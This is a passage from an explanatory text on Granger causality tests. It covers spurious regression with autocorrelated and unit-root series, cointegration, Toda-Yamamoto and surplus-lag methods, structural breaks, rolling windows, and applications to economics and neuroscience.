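A formula that Granger and Newbold took from the statistician Maurice Kendall shows how quickly this happens, even for stationary series. Let X and Y be independent, and let each value be φ times the previous one plus noise. The correlation R between two records of length T then has a variance of about

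$$\operatorname{var}(R) = \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

With 20 observations each, the sample correlation between two independent AR(1) series with the same coefficient φ has a variance of about 0.05 when both are pure noise (φ = 0). When φ = 0.9, the variance is nearly 0.5, about the same as for two observations of pure noise. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions With Stationary Series*, confirmed that positively autocorrelated series can produce spurious regressions without any unit root.

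A longer record does not solve the problem. For stationary series, the estimated correlation shrinks towards zero as the record grows, but the threshold for significance shrinks just as fast. With φ = 0.9, about half of all unconnected pairs would appear related under the usual test, even in a very long record. The problem is worse for random walks. *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* (Johansen, 2007) notes that in Yule's simulations the correlation between independent series did not seem to converge to any value as the record grew. *On the Futility of Testing the Error Term Assumptions in Spurious Regressions* (Giles, 2002) explains that the t statistic grows without limit, so with enough data almost every pair of unrelated random walks will look significantly related.

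Strongly autocorrelated errors are a warning sign of a spurious regression. Granger and Newbold complained that economists kept publishing equations with such errors despite warnings in textbooks. The most extreme example they had met explained 99 percent of the variance and had errors that barely changed from one observation to the next.

### The same problem in Granger's test

Granger's test uses a different regression, which includes Y's own past. If Y is a random walk, its last value accounts for all of its current value except the newest noise, so the remaining errors are independent, as the tables require. The estimated coefficients also converge to the correct values, 1 for Y's last value and 0 for X's.

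But the F statistic still doesn't follow the F table. For a stationary signal, the average of X² over a long record is close to a fixed number, and the theory behind the table relies on this. A random walk's variance keeps growing, and its average square depends on the path that particular walk took, however long the record. This would be harmless if the random-walk regressors were unrelated to the errors, but one regressor in Granger's test is Y's previous value, which is the sum of all Y's earlier errors.

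Simulation results conflict on how much this matters in practice. Maekawa and He (2001), in *On spurious Granger causality*, derived nonstandard distributions for the F statistic and simulated three simple processes. They concluded that the test often finds causality between independent series when one or both are nonstationary. In an earlier simulation, *Identifying Causal Relationships Between Nonstationary Stochastic Processes*, Zapata, Hudson and Garcia compared two common causality tests on raw, differenced and detrended series. They found both tests robust for independent series at every sample size tested.

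Details of the regression probably explain some of the disagreement. If Y is stationary, X is an unrelated random walk and the regression is correctly specified, the usual distribution holds in large samples, so Maekawa and He's warning about a single nonstationary series can't apply to every such pair. But *Spurious Granger Causalities in Integrated Autoregressive Moving Average Processes* reports a much worse case, in which one series has a unit root, the other fluctuates around a fixed trend line, and the F statistic grows in proportion to the length of the record.

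Omitting the constant from the regression is one way to make F keep growing as the record gets longer. Suppose Y rises by a fixed amount at each step, plus noise. Without a constant, Y's last value cannot fully account for the steady rise. An unrelated random walk that stayed above zero for most of the record can account for part of the remainder. The share of the error it removes does not shrink as the record gets longer, so F keeps growing. Including a constant and a trend in both regressions prevents this.

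### When the usual threshold is right

Sims, Stock and Watson (1990) showed in *Inference in Linear Time Series Models with Some Unit Roots* that a test keeps its usual large-sample distribution if one can rewrite the regression so that every coefficient the test sets to zero belongs to a stationary variable with mean zero.

Take a regression with two lags of X, where X is a random walk. Simple algebra gives

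$$b_1 X_{t-1} + b_2 X_{t-2} = b_1 (X_{t-1} - X_{t-2}) + (b_1 + b_2)\, X_{t-2}.$$

The difference in brackets is one step of noise, which is stationary, so a test of b₁ alone is standard. But under Granger's null hypothesis both coefficients are zero, and so is their sum, which multiplies a nonstationary level. Rearranging the terms only moves that level to another lag.

*Cointegration* can. Two series are cointegrated if each wanders but some combination of them is stationary, as when consumption and income both grow while the gap between their logarithms stays within bounds. If X − Y is stationary, then

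$$b X_{t-1} + a Y_{t-1} = b (X_{t-1} - Y_{t-1}) + (a + b)\, Y_{t-1},$$

and b is now a coefficient on a stationary gap, so the ordinary test works. With three signals, it works only if X is part of the stationary combination.

This helps least where a false arrow is most likely, which is when two unconnected signals both have unit roots. Two unconnected random walks cannot be cointegrated, because any combination that includes either of them is also nonstationary. So the ordinary test on the levels of such a pair (the original values, as opposed to their changes) never has its usual distribution.

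Toda and Phillips (1993), in *Vector Autoregressions and Causality*, extended the analysis to systems of any size and called their results for levels "not encouraging". An analyst cannot tell which distribution applies without knowing how many unit roots the system has and how the signals are cointegrated. Even with that knowledge, the right threshold often depends on other unknown features of the system, so nobody can compile a general table of thresholds.

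### Differencing

The simplest repair is the one that worked in Granger and Newbold's experiment.

1. Replace each series with its changes, ΔX_t = X_t − X_{t−1} and ΔY_t = Y_t − Y_{t−1}.
2. Check that the changes look stationary, and difference again if they don't.
3. Run the ordinary Granger test on the changes.

Granger and Newbold did not claim that differencing always prevents spurious regressions. In their simulations with random walks plus noise, differencing left false-positive rates of 7 to 13 percent because the differenced noise was autocorrelated. They suggested building models in both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. In one of their examples, a regression of British consumption on spending and the money stock for 1947 to 1962 explained 99 percent of the variance in levels and none in changes.

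When a fit between the levels of two series disappears after differencing, the fit may have been spurious, or differencing may have removed a real relationship. Hendry and Teräsvirta point out that differencing eliminates long-run relationships between levels, which are often what economists want to study.

A small system shows how much can be lost. Estima's *Toda-Yamamoto Causality Test*, a note from a maker of statistics software, simulates

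$$X_t = X_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad Y_t = Y_{t-1} + 0.025\,(X_{t-1} - Y_{t-1}) + u_t,$$

where both noise terms have variance 1. X wanders freely, and at each step Y closes one fortieth of the gap between them. The influence is slow but decisive, since over time Y goes wherever X goes.

Predicting Y from its own past leaves an error variance of about 1.0253, and adding the level of X lowers it to 1. A test on changes with one lag adds only the latest change in X, which lowers the error variance to about 1.0247. Differencing therefore loses more than 97 percent of the improvement. With 500 observations, the test on changes would usually miss the link.

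### Error-correction models

Cointegration theory grew out of an argument about whether the levels of nonstationary series could be analyzed safely, which Granger doubted. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, Hendry claimed that the difference between two nonstationary series could be stationary, and Granger set out to prove him wrong but proved him right instead. *Co-integration and Error Correction* (Engle and Granger, 1987) turned the idea into a method of estimation and testing.

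An error-correction model predicts the change in Y from past changes and from the last gap between the levels:

$$\Delta Y_t = c + \alpha\,(Y_{t-1} - \beta X_{t-1}) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,\Delta Y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k\,\Delta X_{t-k} + u_t.$$

Here β defines the long-run relation, and α is the speed at which Y returns to it. In Estima's system, β is 1 and α is −0.025. Every term is stationary if X and Y are cointegrated, so the model keeps the long-run relation without the risk of a spurious regression.

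1. Test whether each series has a unit root.
2. If both do, regress Y on X in levels and test whether the residuals are stationary. This requires special thresholds, because the regression has already chosen β to keep the residuals small.
3. If the residuals are stationary, put their last value into the model above as the gap. If they aren't, drop the gap and use changes alone.
4. Test whether α and every b are zero. If any of them is not, X Granger-causes Y.

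Granger also showed that if two series are cointegrated, at least one must Granger-cause the other. They stay together only if one or both adjust to deviations from their long-run relationship, so α cannot be zero in both equations. A hidden common driver can also produce this Granger causality, since two series that follow the same unrecorded trend are cointegrated.

For two cointegrated series, the test in the last step has a chi-squared distribution in large samples. With more than two series, it may have a different distribution. Toda and Phillips considered error-correction models more promising than models in levels, but found cases where tests based on error-correction models also have nonstandard distributions.

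### Errors in the preliminary tests

The procedure above requires several preliminary tests before the test for causality, and an error in any of them affects the result, as Sims and colleagues had already warned. A series whose true coefficient on its own previous value is 0.98 is stationary, but in a short record we cannot distinguish it from one with a coefficient of 1, and the two cases call for different tests. Some signals are neither stationary nor unit-root processes, such as those of a learning agent that drift for a while and then level off.

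For *Some Finite Sample Results on Testing for Granger Noncausality*, Clarke and Mirza surveyed 218 applied papers and found that 173 had tested for cointegration. They then simulated three versions of this practice on systems with known links, using 50 to 400 observations and 5,000 runs per setting. In twelve of their cases, there was no influence in the direction tested. False-positive rates were tolerable in at least half of these cases as long as the noise was not autocorrelated. In two of the twelve, all three versions gave false positives more than 40 percent of the time at every sample size.

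In one of those two cases, Y was stationary, with each value equal to 0.75 times the last plus noise, and X was an unrelated random walk. The analysts in the simulation assumed that both series had unit roots. Clarke and Mirza trace the errors to cointegration tests that reported cointegration too often. A regression of Y on X leaves stationary residuals because Y is itself stationary, so the analyst concludes that the two are cointegrated and fits an error-correction model. Because Y returns to its own mean, α is clearly different from zero, and the analyst wrongly concludes that X Granger-causes Y.

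### Extra lags that the test leaves out

Toda and Yamamoto (1995), in *Statistical inference in vector autoregressions with possibly integrated processes*, found a way to avoid most of these decisions. Juan Dolado and Helmut Lütkepohl independently had the same idea.

1. Find d, the largest number of times that any of the series needs differencing to become stationary. For economic data this is usually 1.
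2. Choose the number of lags, k, in the usual way.
3. Fit the vector autoregression in levels with k + d lags.
4. Test whether the first k lags of X have zero coefficients, and ignore the extra ones. Compare the result with the chi-squared distribution.

The two-lag equation above shows why this works. Suppose k is 1 and d is 1. The regression contains X_{t−1} and X_{t−2}, but the test concerns only b₁, the coefficient on the stationary difference between them. The level has a separate coefficient, b₁ + b₂, which the test does not involve. By the rule of Sims and colleagues, the test statistic therefore has a standard distribution, whether or not the series have unit roots or are cointegrated.

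Chigira and Yamamoto (2003), in *The Granger Non-Causality Test in Cointegrated Vector Autoregressions*, describe the same repair, adding an extra lag, in terms of matrices. Computing the test statistic requires inverting the estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients. When the model is estimated in levels, the errors in some combinations of coefficients shrink much faster than the rest, so their variance is effectively zero and the inversion fails. The extra lag keeps every variance in the test above zero.

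Leaving the last lag out of the test is legitimate if k is right, because its true coefficient is then zero. But the regression still estimates that coefficient, so the extra lag can pick up the effect of the lags being tested. In Estima's system, X_{t−2} differs from X_{t−1} by only one step of noise, so it contains nearly all the information about the level of X. The test can use only the change from X_{t−2} to X_{t−1}, which is all the test on changes could use.

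The coefficient under test is 0.025, and with 500 observations its standard error in the Toda-Yamamoto test is about 0.045, so the test should detect the link about 9 percent of the time at the five percent level. In Estima's simulation, it did so about 10 percent of the time, while the ordinary Granger test detected the link 80 percent of the time on the same data. The Toda-Yamamoto test would need roughly 12,500 observations to match that rate.

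The method controls false positives, as its inventors promised, so Estima goes too far in concluding that it is fundamentally flawed. But academic simulations confirm that it can miss real links. Bauer and Maynard (2010), in *Persistence-Robust Surplus-Lag Granger Causality Testing*, compared three methods: an error-correction procedure with preliminary tests, the Toda-Yamamoto method, and their own variant, which adds the extra lag to X alone. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method detected a fairly weak real link in 100 observations, after Bauer and Maynard adjusted the thresholds to equalize false positives.

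| System | Error correction | Extra lag of both signals | Extra lag of X only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals stationary | 23 | 26 | 26 |
| Unit roots, no cointegration | 95 | 15 | 23 |
| Influence through the long-run relation | 55 | 10 | 17 |
| Cointegrated, influence through recent changes | 27 | 23 | 26 |

The third row shows the kind of system Estima describes, and the loss there is severe. When the influence works through recent changes instead, the extra lag causes little loss. The second row is harder to interpret, because Estima says the method works when the series are not cointegrated, yet here it missed most of the links. In a second set of simulations, with a different noise process and lag lengths chosen from the data, the first two figures in that row were 39 and 37, so the gap almost disappeared.

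Clarke and Mirza are more favorable to extra lags, reporting that they controlled false positives much more consistently than preliminary tests did, "often" with "little loss in power". Chigira and Yamamoto tried to recover the lost power by first testing whether the ordinary levels test is valid and adding the extra lag only if it isn't. This can help, but it again depends on preliminary tests.

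A significant result from the Toda-Yamamoto test is fairly good evidence that one series helps predict the other. A nonsignificant result is weak evidence against prediction if the series might be cointegrated, so a missing arrow in the causal graph doesn't prove that they are independent.

### Bauer and Maynard's surplus lag

The Toda-Yamamoto method still requires the analyst to decide how many times the series need differencing. Bauer and Maynard's variant removes that step. It models only Y and takes X as given, so the analyst doesn't need a correct model of X.

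1. Choose the number of lags of Y by fitting Y without X, as if the null hypothesis were true.
2. Pick a fixed number q of lags of X to test.
3. Fit a regression for Y with those lags of Y and q + 1 lags of X. Other signals can go in as controls.
4. Test the first q lags of X against the chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom.

The algebra is the same as before, except that the surplus lag now serves as the reference point for all the others:

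$$\sum_{j=1}^{q+1} b_j X_{t-j} = \sum_{j=1}^{q} b_j\,(X_{t-j} - X_{t-q-1}) + \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{q+1} b_j\Big) X_{t-q-1}.$$

Each tested coefficient multiplies a difference between two values of X that are at most q steps apart. These differences are stationary for many kinds of X, not just random walks. Bauer and Maynard proved that the chi-squared distribution holds in large samples if X is stationary, has a unit root, or has an autoregressive coefficient so close to 1 that no test could distinguish it from 1. It also holds if X has long memory, meaning that shocks fade extremely slowly, or if its mean jumps a fixed number of times. The analyst therefore doesn't need a preliminary test to find out which of these applies.

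Simulations covered 12 kinds of system, with 1,000 runs of each. With 200 observations, the surplus-lag test had false-positive rates between 4 and 8 percent. The error-correction procedure did about as well on most systems, but its false-positive rate reached 31 percent on one whose signals had near-unit roots, which its preliminary tests could not detect.

Bauer and Maynard then applied the test to a long-standing puzzle about exchange rates. A forward rate is a price agreed today for currency delivered later, and the forward premium is the difference between that rate and the current price. If traders are indifferent to risk and use all available information, the premium should not predict the excess return from holding foreign currency. Earlier tests had found that it does. But the premium is very persistent, and economists disagree about whether it has a near-unit root, long memory or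 structural breaks, so the earlier tests could have found predictability only because they used the wrong distribution.

On 322 months of data for the British pound and the German mark, ordinary Granger tests gave p-values of 0.0004 and 0.0054, depending on the number of lags. The surplus-lag test gave 0.0103, which is weaker evidence but still significant, and the persistence of the premium can no longer account for it.

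The protection is much stronger for X than for Y. Bauer and Maynard's proofs allow jumps in the mean of X but not in Y or the other signals, and they require the noise in Y to have constant variance. If the level of Y shifts during the record, the analyst has to model the shift explicitly.

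## Breaks and regime shifts

A *regime shift* is a change during the record in a signal's level or variance, or in the rules that link signals. If unconnected signals change level, Granger's test tends to find a false link between them. If a real link appears, vanishes or reverses, a test on the whole record averages over the change and may find nothing. Even Bauer and Maynard's surplus-lag test comes with no guarantee when a regime shift occurs in Y.

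### Unconnected signals that change level

Let X and Y be independent white noise with variance 1. Both have mean 0 in the first half of the record and mean 2 in the second half. Neither affects the other.

Over the whole record, each signal has a mean of 1, and its level is always 1 above or 1 below that, which raises its variance from 1 to 2. Two successive values of Y almost always come from the same half, so their covariance is about 1. The same goes for X's last value and Y's next one. The short regression therefore leaves an error variance of 2 − 1²/2 = 1.5. The long regression gives each of the two last values a coefficient of 1/3 and leaves about 1.33. With 200 samples,

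$$F = \frac{1.5 - 1.333}{1.333/197} \approx 25,$$

against a threshold of 3.9. The test reports an equally strong arrow from Y to X. Within each half, the true measure is zero in both directions.

X's past helps predict Y because it contains information about the date. Y's last value is a noisy clue to which half of the record we are in, and X's last value is a second clue. The earlier case of two noisy copies of one hidden signal produced arrows in both directions for much the same reason. Time would be a similar hidden signal for two AI agents that never interact but reduce their exploration on the same schedule.

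A longer record makes the error worse, raising F to about 250 with 2,000 samples. Adding lags weakens the false link, because several past values of Y show which half of the record a sample comes from more reliably than one value does. But with five lags F is still 2.6 on 200 samples, above the threshold of 2.3, and 28 on 2,000. The false link can also appear when the shifts don't coincide. If X rises 30 percent of the way through the record and Y rises at 70 percent, F with one lag is only 3 on 200 samples but 30 on 2,000.

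If the analyst knows when Y shifted, they can easily correct for it by adding a variable to both regressions that is 0 before the shift and 1 afterwards. Both error variances then fall to 1. If the date is unknown, the analyst has to estimate it. *Granger causality tests in the presence of structural changes* describes a method that first locates the breaks and then adjusts the test for them, and applies it to Canadian output and money.

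Another option is to ignore levels. In *Identification of causal relationships in non-stationary time series with an information measure*, Papana, Kyrtsou and colleagues compute transfer entropy from the order of neighbouring values rather than their sizes. Three successive values can come in six orders, and a jump in level disturbs only the few triplets that span it. The method still requires the sequence of orders to be stationary, which they expect to hold "for all practical purposes". That assumption would fail if both signals began to climb steeply at the same time, because rises would become more common in both.

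### Changes in variance

A shared change in variance does less damage. Suppose both signals keep a mean of zero, but their standard deviations triple halfway through. They remain uncorrelated, so Geweke's measure is zero. But the F table assumes that the size of Y's errors is unrelated to the size of X, and here both are large in the same half. The estimated coefficient is therefore less certain than the formula implies, and the false-positive rate rises from 5 percent to about 13 percent, regardless of the record's length. If X became noisier while Y became quieter by the same factor, the rate would fall to about 0.1 percent, and the test would miss real links. Standard errors that allow for changing variance correct both problems in large samples.

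The choice of test can affect conclusions about real data. *Testing instantaneous causality in presence of non constant unconditional variance* (2012) examined 200 observations of the US money stock and producer prices. A bootstrap test designed for changing variance found an instantaneous link at the 10 percent level, but two other tests did not.

Some analysts test whether the volatility of one market predicts the volatility of another. A variance shift is as bad for these tests as a level shift, because when a signal's variance rises, so does the level of its square. *Testing for causality in variance in the presence of breaks* found in simulations that volatility breaks severely distorted such tests, and that checking for these breaks first largely removed the distortions.

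### Broken trends and false reassurance

Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés (2008), in *Granger-Causality in the presence of structural breaks*, proved a more general result for two independent series, each consisting of white noise around either a level that jumps once or a trend line whose slope changes once. The F statistic grows in proportion to the length of the record, so with enough data the test always gives a false positive. They also proved this for series with broken trends after differencing.

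In simulations, the Granger test found a link between 99 percent of independent pairs of series with broken trends after only 50 observations, and between practically all of them after 100. When both series were differenced, the rates were 93 and 100 percent. Artificial series with broken trends also appeared to Granger-cause the real output of the United States from 1909 to 1988 in practically all of 10,000 runs.

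These regressions omit a constant, which can make F grow with the length of the record even without a break. The warning about levels still holds, because F also grows this way in the level-shift example above, which includes a constant.

The reported false-positive rates for differenced series are harder to accept. In the parameters that Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés list, the trends rise by 0.02 to 0.07 per step, while the noise in the differenced series has a variance of 2. A direct calculation from those parameters gives a false-positive rate of about 7 percent when both series are differenced. The growth in the F statistic that the theorem predicts would take millions of observations to show.

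Differencing turns a change in slope into a change in level, so it can still fail when the change in slope is large. If two independent random walks both begin to climb by an extra 2 per step halfway through, their differenced series are exactly the two signals in the level-shift example, and F is again about 25. A single jump in level is much less of a problem, since differencing reduces it to one outlier.

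The usual preliminary tests may not reveal a break. Economists commonly use the Dickey-Fuller test to check for a unit root. Ventosa-Santaulària and Vera-Valdés showed that its result for a series with a broken trend can depend on where the break falls. In the version with a constant and a trend, a break in the first half of a long record makes the series look as if it had a unit root. The analyst then differences the series, runs the test again, and finds that the changes look stationary. The differenced series now seems ready for a Granger test, although the break is still there. Kurozumi and Dashtseren (2011), in *Statistical Inference in Possibly Integrated/Cointegrated Vector Autoregressions*, avoid relying on the unit-root test by combining extra lags with a test for several breaks that works with or without unit roots.

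### Links that come and go

The link between X and Y can also change while their levels stay steady. In the system from the first section, Y is half of X's previous value plus noise, and Geweke's measure is 0.22. If the coefficient switches from 0.5 to −0.5 halfway through, the measure is still 0.22 in each half, but the coefficient and the measure are both zero when the halves are pooled.

A test on the whole record can also miss a brief link. If the coefficient is 0.5 for only 100 of 1,000 steps and zero otherwise, F on the whole record is about 2.4, which is not significant. On the 100 steps with the link, F is 24. A window of 300 steps that includes them gives 7.8, because the other 200 steps dilute the link. A window of 15 steps inside the linked period gives only 3, because there is too little data. The best window is as long as the link lasts, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

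Shi, Phillips and Hurn, in *Change Detection and the Causal Impact of the Yield Curve*, compared three ways of searching for the right window:

- The forward window, which Mark Thoma introduced in 1994, always starts at the first observation and grows by one step at a time.
- The rolling window, from Norman Swanson, has a fixed length and moves forward one step at a time.
- The recursive evolving window is their own proposal. For each end date, it tries every start date that leaves at least a minimum length, and keeps the largest test statistic.

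Searching many windows produces false alarms. With 100 observations and a minimum window of 12, the usual threshold gave at least one false alarm in 9, 16 and 19 percent of runs, respectively. Shi and colleagues therefore simulate 499 records with no link, apply the same search to each, and note the highest statistic. Their threshold is the value that only 5 percent of these maxima exceed. This brought the false-alarm rate close to 5 percent in most settings, though it remained as high as 12 percent for one pair of persistent signals until they added an extra lag.

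The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulated records in which each search detected a moderately strong link. The link lasted for 20 of each record's 100 steps, starting at the midpoint.

| Minimum window | Forward | Rolling | Recursive evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 steps | 27 | 38 | 45 |
| 24 steps | 29 | 49 | 53 |
| 36 steps | 34 | 51 | 54 |

Lengthening the window from 18 to 24 steps helped the rolling search a lot, but going to 36 added little because the extra steps contained no link. With a stronger link, the rolling search did slightly worse at 36 steps than at 24. All three searches did better with more data. When the record had 300 steps and the link again lasted for a fifth of it, the detection rates were 60, 74 and 93 percent. The forward search did worst in every case, especially when the link started late, because it always includes the early data.

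Window length also affects the apparent strength of a link. *Spatio-temporal Granger causality* (2012) simulated a link that changed continuously and estimated it with windows of 50, 200 and 400 steps. Shorter windows gave larger Granger measures. Part of the increase may be real, since a short window averages over less change, but chance also inflates the measure more in short windows. With one lag and no link, the measure still averages about 0.02 in a window of 50 steps and 0.0025 in one of 400. Comparing link strengths is safe only between windows of equal length.

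Rolling windows do not protect against shared level shifts. In the level-shift example, a 100-step window shows no link while it lies entirely on one side of the shift. F reaches about 12 when the shift is at the window's midpoint, then falls as the window moves on, so the analyst sees what looks like a temporary link. A temporary rise in X's variance can likewise look like a stronger link.

Shi and colleagues tested for Granger causality between industrial production and the slope of the yield curve (the gap between short-term and long-term interest rates) in US data from 1980 to March 2015. Their recursive search found twelve episodes in which production Granger-caused the slope when they assumed constant variance, but only three when they allowed the variance to change.

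In the other direction, a test on the whole record detected no influence of the yield curve on production, but the recursive search that allowed for changing variance detected episodes from October 1998 to March 1999 and from April to July 2009. These dates are the ends of windows that were each at least seven years long, so they do not imply that the yield curve affected production for six months and then for four.

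### Money and income in the United States

Thoma and Swanson both used their windows to test whether changes in the money stock predict changes in income, a long-disputed question. In the late 1980s, James Stock and Mark Watson complained in *Interpreting the evidence on money income causality* that researchers using only slightly different specifications had reached "disconcertingly different conclusions".

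*Money and Output Viewed Through a Rolling Window* (Swanson, 1997) reviews conflicting evidence on whether money helps to predict income. Stock and Watson removed a trend from the money series and found that money helped to predict income between 1960 and 1985. The link became insignificant when Friedman and Kuttner extended the sample to 1990, and also when they kept the original period but used a different short-term interest rate. The link may therefore have weakened in the late 1980s, or it may only have been a product of the chosen variables. Thoma, using expanding windows, also found little support for a link.

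Swanson moved a ten-year window through the data month by month, which gave 315 overlapping samples. The estimated number of cointegrating relations fluctuated from one window to the next. Swanson concluded that 120 months were too few to estimate long-run relations, which would explain much of the apparent instability, and that the relation between money and income was stable given enough data. Money was an important predictor of income for the whole period from 1960 to 1996.

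Shi, Hurn and Phillips (2020), in *Causal change detection in possibly integrated systems*, reached a different conclusion with data from 1959 to 2014. Using rolling and recursive windows, they found that money Granger-caused income in the 1980s, when Paul Volcker ran the Federal Reserve. Using a forward window, they found no causality at any point. By 1996 the forward window covered almost the same years as Swanson's full sample, so the disagreement probably comes from the models rather than the period. The ranking of the methods is not entirely settled either. In the 2016 draft of the paper, they rated the rolling window most reliable, but in the published version they preferred the recursive one.

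Many macroeconomists eventually gave up on the question in this form. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), a set of lecture notes, quotes Kilian and Lütkepohl on the reasons, which include sensitivity to detrending and to omitted variables. Kilian and Lütkepohl say researchers instead began asking how income responds to unanticipated changes in money growth. This is closer to asking what an intervention would do, but it assumes that these changes have no common cause with income.

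### Tests that allow for instability

Testing only whether a link ever existed does not require choosing a window. *VAR-based Granger-causality Test in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi and Wang, 2019) describes tests of the hypothesis that the coefficients on X's past are zero at all times. One test computes a statistic for every possible break date outside the first and last 15 percent of the record and uses the largest. Others average the statistics across dates or test for coefficients that drift like a random walk.

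Rossi and Wang tried four such tests on quarterly US data for inflation, unemployment and interest rates from 1959 to 2000. The ordinary Granger test found no evidence that interest rates help predict inflation, with a p-value of 0.22. Three of the four robust tests did, with p-values of 0.03 or less, while the fourth gave 0.20. Rossi and Wang conclude that interest rates predict inflation only sporadically, which is why the ordinary test misses it.

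The robust tests are less sensitive to a steady link because they have to detect many kinds of change. In the same data, the ordinary test found that unemployment Granger-causes inflation, with a p-value of 0.01, but the robust tests gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.08. An analyst who runs all four and reports only the most significant result will also get too many false positives. Shi and colleagues add that such tests cannot identify breaks near the end of the record, which is a problem for anyone monitoring a system as it runs.

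*Quantile Granger causality in the presence of instability* (2025) extends these tests beyond averages. It tests whether X's past helps predict particular parts of Y's distribution, such as its extremes, while allowing the relation to change over time. In its simulations, the tests had correct false-positive rates and high power even when there were no breaks.

### Neurons with changing firing rates

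Shared shifts are common in neuroscience, where researchers often record neurons while an animal responds to a stimulus. Two neurons may both fire faster after a flash of light without influencing each other. Casile, Faghih and Brown (2021), in *Robust point-process Granger causality analysis in presence of exogenous temporal modulations*, simulated two independent neurons whose firing rates rose and fell together around the same moment in each of 40 trials. An established Granger method for *spike trains* (sequences of firing times) produced several false connections.

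The next test used 100 simulated random networks of four neurons, each with 6 real connections out of 16 possible ones, counting a neuron's influence on itself. The older method found about 94 percent of the real connections but also reported 26 percent of the absent ones as real. The cause is the same as in the level-shift example. The model assumed a constant baseline firing rate, so only the terms for influence between neurons could account for the changing rates.

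Casile and colleagues added the missing terms. For one neuron in trial p, the model becomes

$$\log(\text{firing rate at time } t) = \beta_p + \alpha_{c(t)} + \text{effects of recent spikes}.$$

The α terms give each section c of the trial its own baseline, which is the same in every trial. With these terms alone, the false-positive rate in the random networks fell to 3.2 percent, and the method found about as many real connections as before. The false-positive rate was also low, at 3.6 percent, for simulated neurons that generated spikes differently from the model.

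But neurons also respond more strongly in some trials than in others, and they often vary together. When Casile and colleagues multiplied the firing rates of all four neurons by a random factor that changed from trial to trial, the false-positive rate rose to 8.5 percent. The β terms, which give each trial its own overall firing rate, reduced false positives to 3.5 percent and raised the detection of real connections from 92 to 97 percent.

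The usual alternative for continuous brain signals is to subtract the average response from every trial. This doesn't remove the shared shift if response strength varies between trials, because both signals stay above their averages in a trial with an unusually strong response.

The repair needs repeated trials in which the rates rise and fall at the same times, so it can't be used on a single continuous record or when the timing of the response varies. Casile and colleagues also analyzed 12 neurons from a monkey's premotor cortex over 57 trials. The older method found more connections between the neurons than theirs did. Nobody knows the true connections, so they rely on the simulations to judge that their own result is more likely to be correct.

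### Shared transients and external inputs

Even a brief shift can make independent signals appear linked. If two independent noise signals with variance 1 and 1,000 time points both receive a pulse of height 10 for the same ten steps, the Granger F statistic with one lag is about 90, although the pulse affects only 1 percent of the record. Squaring the errors gives large values heavy weight, so a few extreme readings can dominate the regression.

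*VARX Granger analysis* (Parra, Silvan and colleagues, 2025) uses VARX, a vector autoregression with added inputs, which are outside variables that affect the signals. The VARX significance test assumes that the prediction errors are independent and follow the same distribution throughout. The paper warns that a transient shared by several signals, such as a common edge at the start or end of a recording, acts like a strong common driver and can produce a false link.

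Parra and colleagues suggest an alternative to the standard p-values, which is to shift the channels in time relative to one another by random amounts and recompute the statistic. These surrogates help when the signals' own irregularities make the usual distribution wrong, but not when the channels share a transient, because the shift also separates the two pulses. Nearly all the shifted copies of the example above would give a small F, so the original value of 90 would still look highly significant.

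Including the cause of the transient as an external input helps if that cause was recorded. One analysis used recordings from 50 electrodes in a patient's brain while the patient watched films. The input marked each moment when the patient's eyes settled on a new point, so the model could separate the brain's immediate response to new visual information from the activity that followed within the network.

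The input must be external, meaning that the signals do not affect it. In simulations, Parra and colleagues found that including an irrelevant input did not raise the false-positive rate, but treating a variable as external when the signals affected it produced false links. The time of day or the onset of a stimulus is therefore a safe input, but a performance score that depends on both signals can produce false links.

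## The dispute in neuroscience over what the measure means

Brain researchers adopted Granger's test partly because it gives a separate number for each direction of influence. An older tool, cross-correlation, works poorly when influence runs both ways. It shifts one signal against another and finds the delay at which they match best. Bastos and Schoffelen (2016), in *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, explain that this can work for pathways that run mostly one way, such as the one from the eye to the thalamus. But most connections within the cortex run both ways, so the correlation usually has no clear peak.

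The test can also treat each brain rhythm separately, because Geweke showed how to split his measure by frequency. For two signals, the value at frequency f is

$$G_{X \to Y}(f) = \ln \frac{\text{power of } Y \text{ at } f}{\text{power of } Y \text{ at } f \text{ that does not come from } X}.$$

If a fifth of Y's power at 40 hertz comes from X, the Granger measure at that frequency is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The average over all frequencies normally equals the ordinary measure. By 2014, researchers had applied the test to recordings ranging from single neurons and electrodes in the brain to scalp recordings (EEG), magnetic recordings (MEG) and functional MRI, according to *Analysis of sampling artifacts on the Granger causality analysis for topology extraction*.

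### Blood flow and slow scanning

Functional MRI measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through a change in blood oxygen that follows the activity over several seconds, faster in some regions than in others. If region X drives region Y but the blood responds sooner around Y, the scan may show Y's response first.

In theory, this need not invalidate a test based on time order. Anil Seth, Paul Chorley and Lionel Barnett reported in 2013 that convolution with the blood response, which smears each neural event over later readings, does not change the Granger measure, but that slow sampling can.

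An example shows both effects. Let Y again be half of X's previous value plus noise, and suppose that Y is recorded without delay. X's record passes four times through a filter that adds 0.9 times the previous value to each value. One unit of activity in X then appears in its record as 1, 3.6, 4.86, 2.92 and 0.66 over successive steps. X's record peaks two steps after the activity, but Y responds after one step, so Y's peak comes first.

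The Granger measure is still 0.22 from X to Y and zero from Y to X, because each pass through the filter can be undone using only past values.

Suppose the scanner takes a reading only at every second step. The value of X that drives Y falls between two readings, and the forward measure drops to zero. But the smeared record of X still contains some activity from three steps ago, and so does the previous reading of Y. Y's past therefore helps to predict the record of X, and the backward measure is about 0.01. The only influence detected is a weak one from Y to X, which is the wrong direction.

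Real scanners are much slower than this relative to the brain, commonly with two seconds between scans. *Granger causality revisited* (Friston, Bastos and colleagues, 2014) simulates signals that take 4 to 8 milliseconds to travel between two areas, so 250 to 500 such trips would fit between scans. The theoretical guarantee also covers only a response that starts at once and builds up slowly. If the response in one region starts late, the extra lag is a pure delay and can reverse the inferred direction of influence. Measurement noise is another problem, because undoing a slow filter amplifies it.

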